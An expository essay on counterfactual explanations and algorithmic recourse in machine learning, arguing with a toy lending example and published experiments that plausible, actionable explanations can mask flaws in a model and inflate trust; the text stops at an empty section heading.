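# Counterfactual explanations and recourse: how requirements on explanations can give a false sense of model quality

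## What counterfactual explanations are and what is asked of them

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's case would have had to differ for a predictive model to give another output. Researchers developed the idea for black-box models, whose decision logic is either too complex for people to follow or kept secret by the owner. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use such models to help decide about loans, bail, treatment and jobs. When the explanation also serves as advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision, researchers use the term recourse.

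Since 2017, researchers have proposed properties that counterfactual explanations should have, which the technical literature calls "desiderata". For example, the suggested change should be small, realistic and within the person's power. Critics object that a poor model can yield explanations that meet all of these requirements, and that people who read them may then trust the model more than they should. Judging this objection requires knowing how the explanations are produced, because much of what makes them look sensible comes from the search procedure that someone designed to find them.

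### The rejected applicant

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) begins with a 28-year-old software engineer who wants a mortgage. The bank's model rejects her application, and she wants to know why and what she can do to get the loan later. Showing her the inside of the model would answer neither question, since a modern model may contain millions of interacting numbers.

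Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a model's decisions without describing its internal workings. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their behaviour to get a better one next time.

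They also noted that a counterfactual explanation describes only what the model "believes", and that those beliefs "need not reflect reality". If a man trusts people because they are Capricorns, then "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" correctly explains his trust, even though the belief behind it is silly.

### The search

To train a model, an engineer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until the outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues turned this round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the altered record x′ that solves

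> min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual record, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record, and y′ is the output she wants. The squared term is the loss, which falls to zero as the output reaches the target. The distance between the two records, d, stands in for the effort the change would take. λ sets how much the loss counts relative to that distance. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

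Later work usually applies the weight λ to the cost instead of the loss. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form in which the search minimises the loss plus λ times a cost. The cost can combine several penalties, one for each property the designer cares about.

The choice of counterfactual depends heavily on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues divide the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much its values typically vary, and add up the results. A change of a given size therefore adds less to the distance if the feature varies widely across the population. Summing absolute rather than squared changes also favours counterfactuals that alter only a few features.

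They showed the effect of a bad choice of distance measure with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have earned an average prediction for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which no student has, and an exam score of 20.6. When they adjusted each feature for its spread, the answer for the same student and network became a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

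The experiment also exposed the network's bias, because the counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, because it shows only some of the factors the decision depends on.

### The requirements

Lists of requirements for explanations are older than counterfactual explanations. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) starts from a list that Swartout and Moore wrote in 1993 for expert systems, the rule-based programs of earlier AI. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (2020), Verma, Dickerson and Hines rated existing counterfactual algorithms against a rubric of desirable properties.

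A counterfactual explanation must at least have *validity*, meaning that the model gives the target output for the altered record. Wachter and colleagues built this requirement in as the loss term. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) measure validity separately in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, because a search can run out of steps before it flips the decision.

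*Proximity* means that the counterfactual is close to the original input, and *sparsity* means that few features change. Both requirements come from Wachter and colleagues. They took the idea of the "closest possible world" from the philosopher David Lewis, and they wanted few changes because people find them easier to understand. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that not everyone accepts this argument for sparsity.

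*Actionability* means that the person could make the change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, introduced this requirement because a search without limits may produce changes such as becoming younger. Their method returns a list of alternative changes. For example, a hypothetical credit applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. For linear models, which add up weighted features, the method can also prove that a given person has no way to reverse the decision.

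A counterfactual is *plausible* if it looks like real data from the target class. In lending, for example, a rejected applicant who follows the advice should end up with a profile like those of people who repaid their loans (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Training*). *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) and *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) introduced the requirement. *FACE* gives the example of a severely disabled applicant for life insurance whom the nearest counterfactual advises to do more sport. Its second reason for requiring plausibility is that models tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, so an applicant who moves into such a region may get the loan and then default.

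Wachter and colleagues had already asked for *diversity*, meaning several different counterfactuals, because a single one may point to something the applicant cannot change. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, gave the first concrete method, which forbids the changes used in each explanation and then searches again. Mothilal and colleagues instead reward sets of counterfactuals that are far apart, which conflicts with keeping each one near the applicant.

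*Robustness* became a requirement when researchers noticed that lenders retrain their models. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) reports experiments in which such updates invalidated earlier advice, and proves a trade-off between the effort advice requires and its chance of being invalidated. In response, *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) proposes a search for changes that still work under the worst model update within a set range. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), robustness instead means that similar people should receive similar explanations.

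The last requirement is *respect for causes*. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank that approves a loan when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. If only one feature changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. Suppose, however, that people in her position save 30 per cent of what they earn. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to her balance, which adds $15,000 to her score, and together with the raise this closes the $25,000 gap. A salary of $85,000 is therefore enough, which is $15,000 less than in the nearest counterfactual that changes salary alone. In other cases, the side effects of a change cancel its benefit, and someone who follows advice that ignores them gains nothing.

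### How methods make a counterfactual realistic

Plausibility is the most complicated of these requirements to implement, because the search method needs a description of what real data look like. This usually comes from a surrogate model, a second model that learns the patterns in the data and keeps the search within them.

REVISE, the method of Joshi and colleagues, first trains a generative model, usually a variational autoencoder, on the same records that trained the lender's classifier. Its encoder compresses a record into a short code, and its decoder turns a code back into a full record. Because the decoder was trained on real clients' records, it tends to produce records that resemble them. To explain a refusal, the method encodes the applicant's record and changes the code in small steps, each chosen to bring the classifier's output closer to approval while keeping the record near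 the original. After each step, it decodes the new code and passes the resulting record to the classifier. The search stops when the decision flips, and the method gives the differences between the original record and the new one as advice.

Poyiadzi and colleagues' method, FACE, doesn't use a generative model. It links each record in the data to its near neighbours and gives links through crowded regions low weights. It deletes links that represent impossible changes, then finds the path with the lowest total weight from the applicant to someone whom the model approves with enough confidence and who has enough similar people nearby in the data. The counterfactual is therefore an actual record, connected to the applicant through other actual records. This addresses the case of a low-skilled applicant who is told to double her salary when she would have to gain skills first.

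### When the requirements collide

Joshi and colleagues compared REVISE with the sparser method of Ustun and colleagues on clients whom a model expected to default on their credit. For one client and a linear classifier, the two gave the following advice (REVISE figures rounded):

| Feature | Client's record | Ustun and colleagues | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent payment | 80 | 6,010 | 28 |
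| Highest payment in six months | 110 | no change | 100 |
| Most recent bill | 2,050 | no change | 1,768 |
| Highest bill in six months | 2,240 | no change | 3,461 |
| Months of high spending, out of six | 6 | no change | 0.05 |
| Times overdue | 1 | no change | 1.76 |
| Total months overdue | 12 | no change | 1.05 |
| Marital status "other" | no | yes | no change |

The sparse advice changes two features, and one of them is a payment 75 times the client's last one. Joshi and colleagues call changes of that size unrealistic. REVISE avoids the huge payment but gives up sparsity by changing seven features. The result is also hard to call actionable, because the client would have to pay less than before and to have been overdue for one month instead of the recorded twelve. For a neural network classifier, REVISE produced a record whose highest bill in six months was smaller than its most recent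 bill, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out themselves. A surrogate model makes realistic records more likely but does not guarantee them.

These clashes are common. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, writes that many of the usual measures are "not aligned and even contradictory", and that beyond checking validity there are no clear guidelines on which to use. Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that pursuing one requirement can damage others. So whoever builds the explainer has to choose between requirements, and the applicant sees only the result.

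### Fidelity, trust and model quality

Mothilal and colleagues write that counterfactuals are "always truthful" to the underlying model because they show its own outputs, whereas many rival methods explain a simplified copy. They are referring to fidelity, the agreement between an explanation and the model's output. Every valid counterfactual has fidelity, so it cannot help anyone choose between valid counterfactuals, as Altmeyer and colleagues argued in 2023.

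They illustrated this with a classifier of handwritten digits that was right on more than 90 per cent of test images. Three methods each altered a picture of a nine until the classifier labelled it a seven with very high probability. Wachter and colleagues' method left the picture looking almost exactly like the original nine. Another method produced something like an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model. The picture from REVISE looked much more like a seven. All three pictures have the same fidelity, but they can hardly all be faithful, which for counterfactuals means consistent with what the model has learned about the target class. A realistic picture can also be unfaithful. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* warns that a search may exploit a local quirk of the classifier that reveals little about how it behaves in general.

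A counterfactual is called plausible when it resembles real data, but research on explanations in general uses "plausible" for an account that merely sounds right. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalising the contrast between explanations that are plausible in this second sense and faithful ones. The two senses are easy to confuse, because a record that resembles real clients will often also sound right to a loan officer.

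Trust is what people say or feel about a model, and reliance is whether they act on its predictions. Overreliance is following a prediction when it is wrong. A questionnaire can measure trust without measuring reliance or overreliance. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of an animal-recognition model. They expressed no lack of trust in its predictions, but the researchers did not analyse whether the explanations had increased that trust. Choosing between explanations also does not show whether people would follow a prediction.

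"Model quality" can mean several things. A lender may mean that the model is usually right about ordinary applicants. The same model may still fail on unusual ones, as the digit classifier did when it read a nine as a seven after a barely visible change. A model can also be right for bad reasons. Stefanowski reports on face-recognition networks that consistently classified people wearing neckties as not smiling. A network like that could score well on a test set with few neckties, and its users would have no reason to suspect a problem.

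Those who promote counterfactual explanations have hoped from the start that they would build trust. Wachter and colleagues call trust essential if society is to accept algorithmic decisions, and Karimi and colleagues' survey names it as an aim of recourse. The dispute is over whether the explanations give people grounds for that trust. The inference that critics reject runs in three steps:

1. The explanation looks sensible: it names a modest, realistic change that the applicant could make and that a loan officer would accept as a reason.
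2. So the model reasons sensibly: it must have refused the loan on grounds of that kind.
3. So its predictions deserve trust, including those for applicants whose explanations nobody has read.

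## Why meeting the requirements does not show that a model is good

A sensible explanation does not establish that the model reasons sensibly, because it shows only that the model would approve one altered record. The model's decisions on many other records also matter, including valid counterfactuals that the search passed over.

### One counterfactual out of many

A search for a counterfactual returns a record that the model would approve and that meets the requirements. This proves that at least one such record exists, but it doesn't show how many other approved records fail the requirements or how close those records are to the applicant. Even if only one approved record in a million met the requirements, a good enough search would find that one and present it.

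In *ECCCos from the Black Box*, Altmeyer (2024) concedes that a plausible counterfactual shows that the model has learned at least some of the patterns in the data. But if implausible counterfactuals are also valid, showing only the plausible ones may create "a wrong sense of trust in untrustworthy models".

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* distinguishes two kinds of validity. An explanation has weak validity if putting the new values into this one record changes the decision. It has strong validity if no record with those values gets the original decision. For example, a classifier picks an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. If the friend liked skiing, it would pick the mountains. But on a mild day it picks the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing, so "skiing" has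 only weak validity as an explanation. The paper proves that no method can answer every query with a strongly valid explanation that uses only values that differ from the original record. Nearly all existing methods offer only weak validity.

A search for the nearest counterfactual establishes that every record closer to the applicant than that counterfactual must get the same decision as she did (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022, *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*). With a plausibility filter, this guarantee covers only the plausible records nearby. An implausible record right next to hers may flip the decision without anyone noticing.

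### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a bank uses one of two lending models, with income measured in thousands:

- Model G approves an application if income is at least 40.
- Model F approves it if income + 10 × (phone numbers listed − 1) is at least 40.

Nearly all past applicants listed one phone number. The two models therefore make nearly the same predictions on test data, and their accuracy gives the bank no way to tell them apart. They differ only on applications of a kind that the data hardly contain:

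| Income | Phone numbers | Model G | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | reject | reject |
| 40 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 30 | 2 | reject | approve |
| 20 | 3 | reject | approve |

An applicant with an income of 30 and one phone number asks why the bank refused her. Under G, she needs an income of 40 to be approved. Under F, an income of 40 would also work, but so would listing a second phone number, which changes only one feature and is far easier than getting a raise. Because almost no real applicant has two numbers on file, a plausibility filter discards that option, and the method returns "income 40" for both models. The explanation is valid, sparse and realistic for both, but it leaves out the effect of the second phone number, which is the one fact that shows F is a bad model.

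Wachter and colleagues' distance measure can have the same effect as a generative surrogate model. It divides by each feature's median absolute deviation, which is zero for the number of phones because more than half of the applicants list exactly one. Any change to the number of phones therefore counts as infinitely large, unless whoever builds the explainer adjusts the formula.

### Plausible and faithful, defined

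In 2023, Altmeyer and colleagues gave plausibility and faithfulness parallel definitions. Here y⁺ is the output the applicant wants, θ stands for the model's weights, and "~" means "is drawn from":

> plausible:  x′ ~ p(x | y⁺)
>
> faithful:  x′ ~ p_θ(x | y⁺)

The distribution p(x | y⁺) describes actual records in the target class, and p_θ(x | y⁺) describes what the model has learned about them. If the two are close, faithful counterfactuals will also be plausible. If they are far apart, a method that requires plausible counterfactuals has to draw on a source other than the model.

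Altmeyer and colleagues estimate p_θ(x | y⁺) because a classifier does not provide it directly. They treat a high raw score from the network for the target class as a sign that a record is typical of that class under the model. They start from a random record and repeatedly adjust it to raise the score, adding a little random noise each time. Many such runs give an approximate sample from p_θ(x | y⁺). They measure a counterfactual's unfaithfulness by its average distance from this sample, and its implausibility by its average distance from real records in the class.

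Under these definitions, almost any record could in principle be "drawn from" a distribution, if only rarely. Altmeyer acknowledges that Nico Potyka and Francesco Leofante rightly asked how high the probability has to be. *Counterfactual Training*, by Altmeyer and colleagues, sets it at 1 − δ, but δ is just "some small value", so the threshold is still unspecified. A second problem is that two networks can agree on every prediction and still imply different distributions for the target class. This is possible because adding the same amount to a record's score for every class leaves the prediction unchanged, and that amount can differ from record to record.

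The definitions do separate the bank's models, F and G. Suppose that each model's picture of an approved applicant gives equal weight to every combination it would approve, with incomes from 0 to 100 and one to five phone numbers. A quarter of the records drawn from F's picture then have an income below 40, and none of those drawn from G's do. However, four in five of G's records list more than one phone number, which real applicants hardly ever do. G's picture is unrealistic even though its rule is sound, because a classifier can decide well without learning what applicants look like. An implausible but faithful counterfactual is therefore a reason to examine the model further, but not proof that the model decides badly.

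*Counterfactual Training* treats plausibility as a test of the model. Altmeyer and colleagues say that a model has "explanatory capacity" to the extent that its valid, faithfully generated counterfactuals are also plausible and actionable. Plausibility that comes from a surrogate model does not count towards this capacity.

### What the explanation is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much an explanation should change someone's mind about a model. Suppose a loan officer knows that the bank uses either G or F, and gives G a probability of 0.7. The officer then reads the explanation "income 40", abbreviated here as E:

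> P(G | E) = 0.7 × P(E | G) / (0.7 × P(E | G) + 0.3 × P(E | F))

With the plausibility filter in place, the explanation is equally probable under both models, so the two probabilities cancel and the officer's confidence in G stays at 0.7. Even after reading a thousand such explanations, for a thousand applicants with one phone number each, the officer should still give G a probability of 0.7.

Suppose that a method without the filter returns "income 40" with probability 0.9 under G but only 0.3 under F, where it often returns the second phone number instead. If it returns "income 40", the officer's confidence in G rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09) = 0.875. If it returns the second phone number, which the filter would have removed, the officer knows that the bank uses the bad model, F, because that change does not work under G.

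*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns tools that describe a model's workings in words, also requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it. The paper cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods give the same output even after someone randomises the model's weights. Such methods explain nothing about the model. Counterfactual methods do better because the model has to approve the altered record. "Income 40" would therefore rule out a model that rejects everybody at that income, but it can't distinguish G from F.

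### Is the flaw harmless?

Nearly all applicants list one phone number, so F treats nearly all of them the same way G does. Someone could defend F by saying that the phone numbers make no practical difference. This defence would succeed if the application form had room for only one number, because F and G would then never differ on an application.

If the form accepts several numbers, the defence depends on future applications looking like past ones. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that both models and explanations can easily be wrong in regions that the training data barely cover but that later come up in practice. They split people from a census data set into two groups with different proportions of high and low earners, and tested four explanation methods on each. They measured how reliably people with the same explanation got the same prediction. Every method scored differently on the two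 groups, and the best method for one group was not the best for the other. They advise against using an explanation method without checking it on the population it will serve.

Applicants also have a motive to submit unusual records. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a woman who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank probably won't ask her to prove. Under F, a person with an income of 20 only has to list three phone numbers to get a loan. Once a loan broker discovers this, such applications, which were rare in the test data, may become common, and they will come from the people the bank most wants to refuse.

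### The link to adversarial examples

The application with extra phone numbers is a simple adversarial example. The same search can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent. In their view, the two differ in meaning. People can describe a change of income in words, but not slight changes to hundreds of pixels.

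Freiesleben disagrees. He argues that an image classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, because one could search for the closest image that gets a different label, but it would have no adversarial examples, because nobody could fool it. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different output, whether or not that output is correct. An adversarial example need only be close enough for the attacker's purposes, but the model must get it wrong. If phone numbers have no bearing on repayment and people with an income of 30 tend to default, then under F the application with an income of 30 and two numbers is adversarial, while the one with an income of 40 is a counterfactual that the model gets right.

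Freiesleben also observes a trade-off between realism and misclassification, because misclassified inputs are easier to find at the edges of the real data or slightly outside it. A search restricted to realistic records therefore tends to avoid the regions where the model is most likely to be wrong.

Realism doesn't exclude adversarial examples altogether, because attackers can aim for it too. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared counterfactual methods with attacks on models. For a model whose score is locally linear, f(x) = w·x + b, they proved that with suitable settings the method of Wachter and colleagues makes the same change as two well-known attacks, DeepFool and that of Carlini and Wagner:

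> δ = (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖² × w

Here s is the target score, and δ is the shortest step that reaches it. They also compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that uses a variational autoencoder to keep records realistic, with an attack that uses a generative model for the same purpose. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and may change every feature.

Experiments agreed with the proofs. Using a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, Pawelczyk and colleagues compared how the methods ranked the features when altering a record. The rank correlation was 0.97 between Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool, and 1.00 between C-CHVAE and the realistic attack. It was only 0.65 to 0.71 between a method that used a generative model and one that did not. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers are "tricking their own models by issuing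 counterfactual explanations". Their experiments do not settle this question, because they compared the altered records with each other and did not check whether the model's new decisions were wrong.

For images, *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* finds that most leading methods limit the search for counterfactuals to images a generative model can produce, but do not check that the classifier responds robustly to the change. They therefore have no protection against the classifier's local quirks.

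### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, recommend that researchers stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. They use the word in its other sense, to mean how convincing people find an explanation. Their examples are mostly heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered for a prediction. Researchers often score a heatmap by how well it overlaps with the area a person marked as important. In a review that Jin and colleagues cite, plausibility was the most popular of twelve criteria, measured in 68 of 181 papers with quantitative evaluations.

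Jin and colleagues are mainly concerned with wrong predictions. If a designer makes all of a model's explanations more convincing, the explanations of its mistakes become more convincing too. This can happen even if every explanation describes the model truthfully, which they assume for most of their argument. They also reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 brain scans, with an AI model's prediction and heatmap to help them. They report that the reanalysis supports their assumption that doctors are more likely to accept a prediction when its explanation looks right to them.

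They then prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, a person working with the AI can't outperform the better of the two working alone. Suppose the AI is right in 80 per cent of cases and a doctor in 70 per cent. If the doctor accepts 60 per cent of the AI's correct answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, their joint accuracy is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76 per cent. To beat the AI, the doctor has to accept its correct answers sufficiently more often than its wrong ones. A doctor who accepts 90 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, and who is right in 70 per cent of the remaining cases, reaches 87.4 per cent.

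It is less clear how far real explanations meet this condition. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. In another study of 16 explanation methods for grading brain tumours, they found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions. So the link may be weak rather than absent.

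This evidence comes from heatmaps, but the argument also applies to counterfactuals that a surrogate model has made realistic. The surrogate learns what applicants look like, but nothing in its training indicates whether a particular refusal was a mistake. Two applicants with an income of 35 would both get the explanation "income 40", and it would look equally realistic for both, even if one would have repaid the loan and the other would have defaulted. Jin and colleagues would prefer explanations to work like statistical tests, which nobody designs to favour a particular hypothesis.

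### In defence of leaving things out

An explanation can leave things out without being deceptive. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares explanations of AI models to the deliberate simplifications in science called idealisations. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference to how the gas behaves. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, by contrast, assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This simplification put too much of the blame on farms.

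For Sullivan, an explanation has to be judged by its purpose. An explanation meant as advice may leave out even the main reasons for the model's decision, as long as the adviser makes clear that it does not explain the decision. The bank may therefore advise the applicant to aim for an income of 40 without mentioning phone numbers, but it may not show an auditor the same statement as evidence that the model is sound. One test Sullivan discusses for that purpose is to remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. A version for this example would be to vary the number of phones while holding income at 30, which G would pass and F would fail.

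Sullivan's defence of idealisation does not cover most current practice. She finds that researchers often evaluate recourse by how well people understand the model, when they should ask whether people find the advice feasible. Most recourse methods also ignore how features affect one another in the real world, which matters a great deal for advice.

A simpler defence of the requirements is that people who want a loan need usable advice more than insight into the model. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* cites work by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, who argues that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. According to Freiesleben's summary of Byrne's research, the counterfactuals people come up with themselves also tend to involve things within someone's control and avoid the highly improbable. These preferences are close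 to the requirements of actionability and plausibility. And if the bank told the applicant about the phone numbers, she might get a loan she can't repay.

This is a good defence of the requirements when explanations are used to give advice. But Wachter and colleagues also wanted explanations to help people contest decisions, and the plausibility filter can harm an applicant who wants to do that. Suppose the bank uses F, refuses a reliable borrower with an income of 38, and lends to someone with an income of 20 who listed three phone numbers. The reliable borrower has strong grounds for complaint, but the explanation "income 40" gives her no reason to suspect that she does.

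## Experiments that compare explanations of strong and weak models

The bank's models F and G are invented, and so is the filter that makes their explanations identical. To find out whether the same thing happens with real networks, researchers can explain a strong and a weak model with the same method and compare the results. Altmeyer and colleagues did this in 2023. Their example of the nine that became a seven came from a single network, which they had done nothing to make robust or better at estimating its own uncertainty. To show which of the three pictures reflected what the network had learned, they needed more than one network and a search that relies only on the network being explained.

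### A search without a surrogate model

ECCCo, short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals, looks for the record x′ with the lowest value of

> L(x′, y⁺) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′ | y⁺) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

L is the loss and d is the distance, as in Wachter and colleagues' search. E is the energy, the negative of the network's raw score for the target class. Penalising energy therefore moves the search towards records that count as typical of the class under the model.

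Ω penalises uncertainty. Many networks estimate their own uncertainty badly, so ECCCo uses conformal prediction, a procedure that calibrates any classifier on held-out records. For each of these records, it computes one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It then finds the value that, say, 90 per cent of the results stay below. If this value is 0.7, a new record gets every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A record with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one label, while a record with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both. Ω grows with the number of labels a record gets.

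Apart from this calibration, the formula does not depend on what real records in the target class look like. If an ECCCo counterfactual is realistic, the realism must come from the classifier or from the original record, since the distance term keeps the counterfactual close to that record.

Altmeyer and colleagues score the results by implausibility and unfaithfulness, the average distances from real records and from records sampled from the network. Their sampling procedure, Langevin dynamics, repeats the step

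> xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) · ∇E(xⱼ | y⁺) + ε · rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the random noise. With infinitely many, infinitely small steps, the records would follow the network's distribution exactly. Altmeyer and colleagues take 500 steps and, as is common, set the noise separately from the step size. They give the gradient a weight of 1 and the noise a size of 0.01, where the formula would require about 1.4. With so little noise, the procedure mostly climbs towards the highest score, so the samples gather near the peaks of the network's score instead of spreading over all the records that are typical under its distribution.

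### Two ensembles, eight data sets

The most useful comparison is between two ensembles of five networks each. Altmeyer and colleagues trained the ordinary ensemble only to predict labels. The other consists of joint energy models, which also learn to model the data. Training lowers the energy of real records and raises the energy of records the network generates. Earlier research had linked this kind of training to better resistance to adversarial examples, so Altmeyer and colleagues expected it to make ECCCo's counterfactuals more plausible.

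Each run generated explanations for 100 randomly drawn records, each with a random target class. There were 50 runs on tabular and synthetic data and ten on images. The first three data sets in the table are artificial patterns of points on a plane, and the last two contain pictures of digits and clothes. California Housing contains census data on house prices, and Give Me Some Credit is used to predict which borrowers will get into financial distress within two years. "Joint" stands for the joint-energy ensemble. Lower implausibility is better, and the scores can only be compared within a row.

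| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, joint | REVISE implausibility, ordinary | REVISE implausibility, joint | ECCCo implausibility, ordinary | ECCCo implausibility, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly Separable | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Moons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Circles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| California Housing | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.94 | 0.69 |
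| Give Me Some Credit | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.13 | 0.78 |
| German Credit | 0.51 | 0.54 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

On California Housing, REVISE, which uses a generative surrogate model, produces equally realistic counterfactuals for the ordinary ensemble and the joint-energy ensemble. Their implausibility scores are 0.58 and 0.59, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With ECCCo, implausibility falls from 1.94 for the ordinary ensemble to 0.69 for the joint-energy ensemble. The pattern is the same on Give Me Some Credit. Someone who saw only how realistic the REVISE counterfactuals were could not tell which ensemble had learned more about the data.

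On California Housing, the realistic explanations from REVISE are much more faithful to the joint-energy ensemble than to the ordinary one, with unfaithfulness scores of 1.39 and 3.96. For the joint-energy ensemble, REVISE is as faithful as ECCCo, which scores 1.40. Using a surrogate model therefore does not reduce faithfulness when the classifier and the surrogate have learned roughly the same picture of the data, but a reader of the explanation cannot see whether they have.

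Requiring counterfactuals to be close to the original record can hide a model's weaknesses, much as requiring them to be plausible does. Wachter and colleagues' method uses no surrogate, yet its results show little difference between the two ensembles. Its implausibility is 1.13 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.99 for the joint-energy ensemble on California Housing, and 0.95 for both on Give Me Some Credit. The method's distance penalty keeps counterfactuals near the original, real record, so the search seldom reaches the regions where the ensembles differ.

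Even a mild restriction to realistic records can narrow the gap between the two ensembles. The ECCCo+ variant searches only along the directions in which real data vary most. On California Housing, this reduces the gap from 1.25 to 0.60, mainly because the ordinary ensemble's counterfactuals look more realistic.

The table covers only valid counterfactuals, which makes REVISE look better than it is. On California Housing, REVISE found a valid counterfactual in 74 per cent of cases for the ordinary ensemble and 62 per cent for the joint-energy ensemble, while ECCCo found one in almost all cases for both. A user who treated REVISE's failed searches as a warning sign would therefore have wrongly suspected the joint-energy ensemble.

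### What the better model is better at

The ordinary ensemble is slightly more accurate on both California Housing and Give Me Some Credit, so a lender who cares only about ordinary applicants would have no reason to prefer the joint-energy ensemble. On Moons, both ensembles reach an accuracy of 1.00, but the implausibility of ECCCo's counterfactuals is more than four times as high for the ordinary ensemble. Implausibility evidently depends on something other than accuracy on ordinary records.

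The counterfactuals reflect how closely what the network has learned about each class resembles the real data. This resemblance may well affect how a model treats unusual inputs, but Altmeyer and colleagues did not test this. They report accuracy and two related scores on ordinary test data, and rely on earlier research for the link to robustness. They also did not check whether either ensemble predicts for sound reasons. Their hope that researchers can use counterfactuals to "discern trustworthy models from unreliable ones" therefore goes beyond what they measured.

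They also conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals "if and only if" the model has learned plausible explanations for the data. The last three rows of the table do not fit this well. On German Credit, the two ensembles have the same implausibility, and on both image data sets the joint-energy ensemble does slightly worse.

These exceptions may have occurred because the models had not learned the data well. Both German Credit ensembles were right only about half the time, so perhaps neither had learned much. The joint-energy ensembles were also less accurate on images, and may have learned those data poorly despite their training. Confirming this would require a separate measure of how well each model had learned the data, and the study provides none apart from some pictures of generated samples. Without such a measure, anyone can explain away an exception by saying that the model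 must not have learned the data. An "if and only if" claim would also require many models that range in quality, but this study mostly compares two ways of training.

### Problems with the scores

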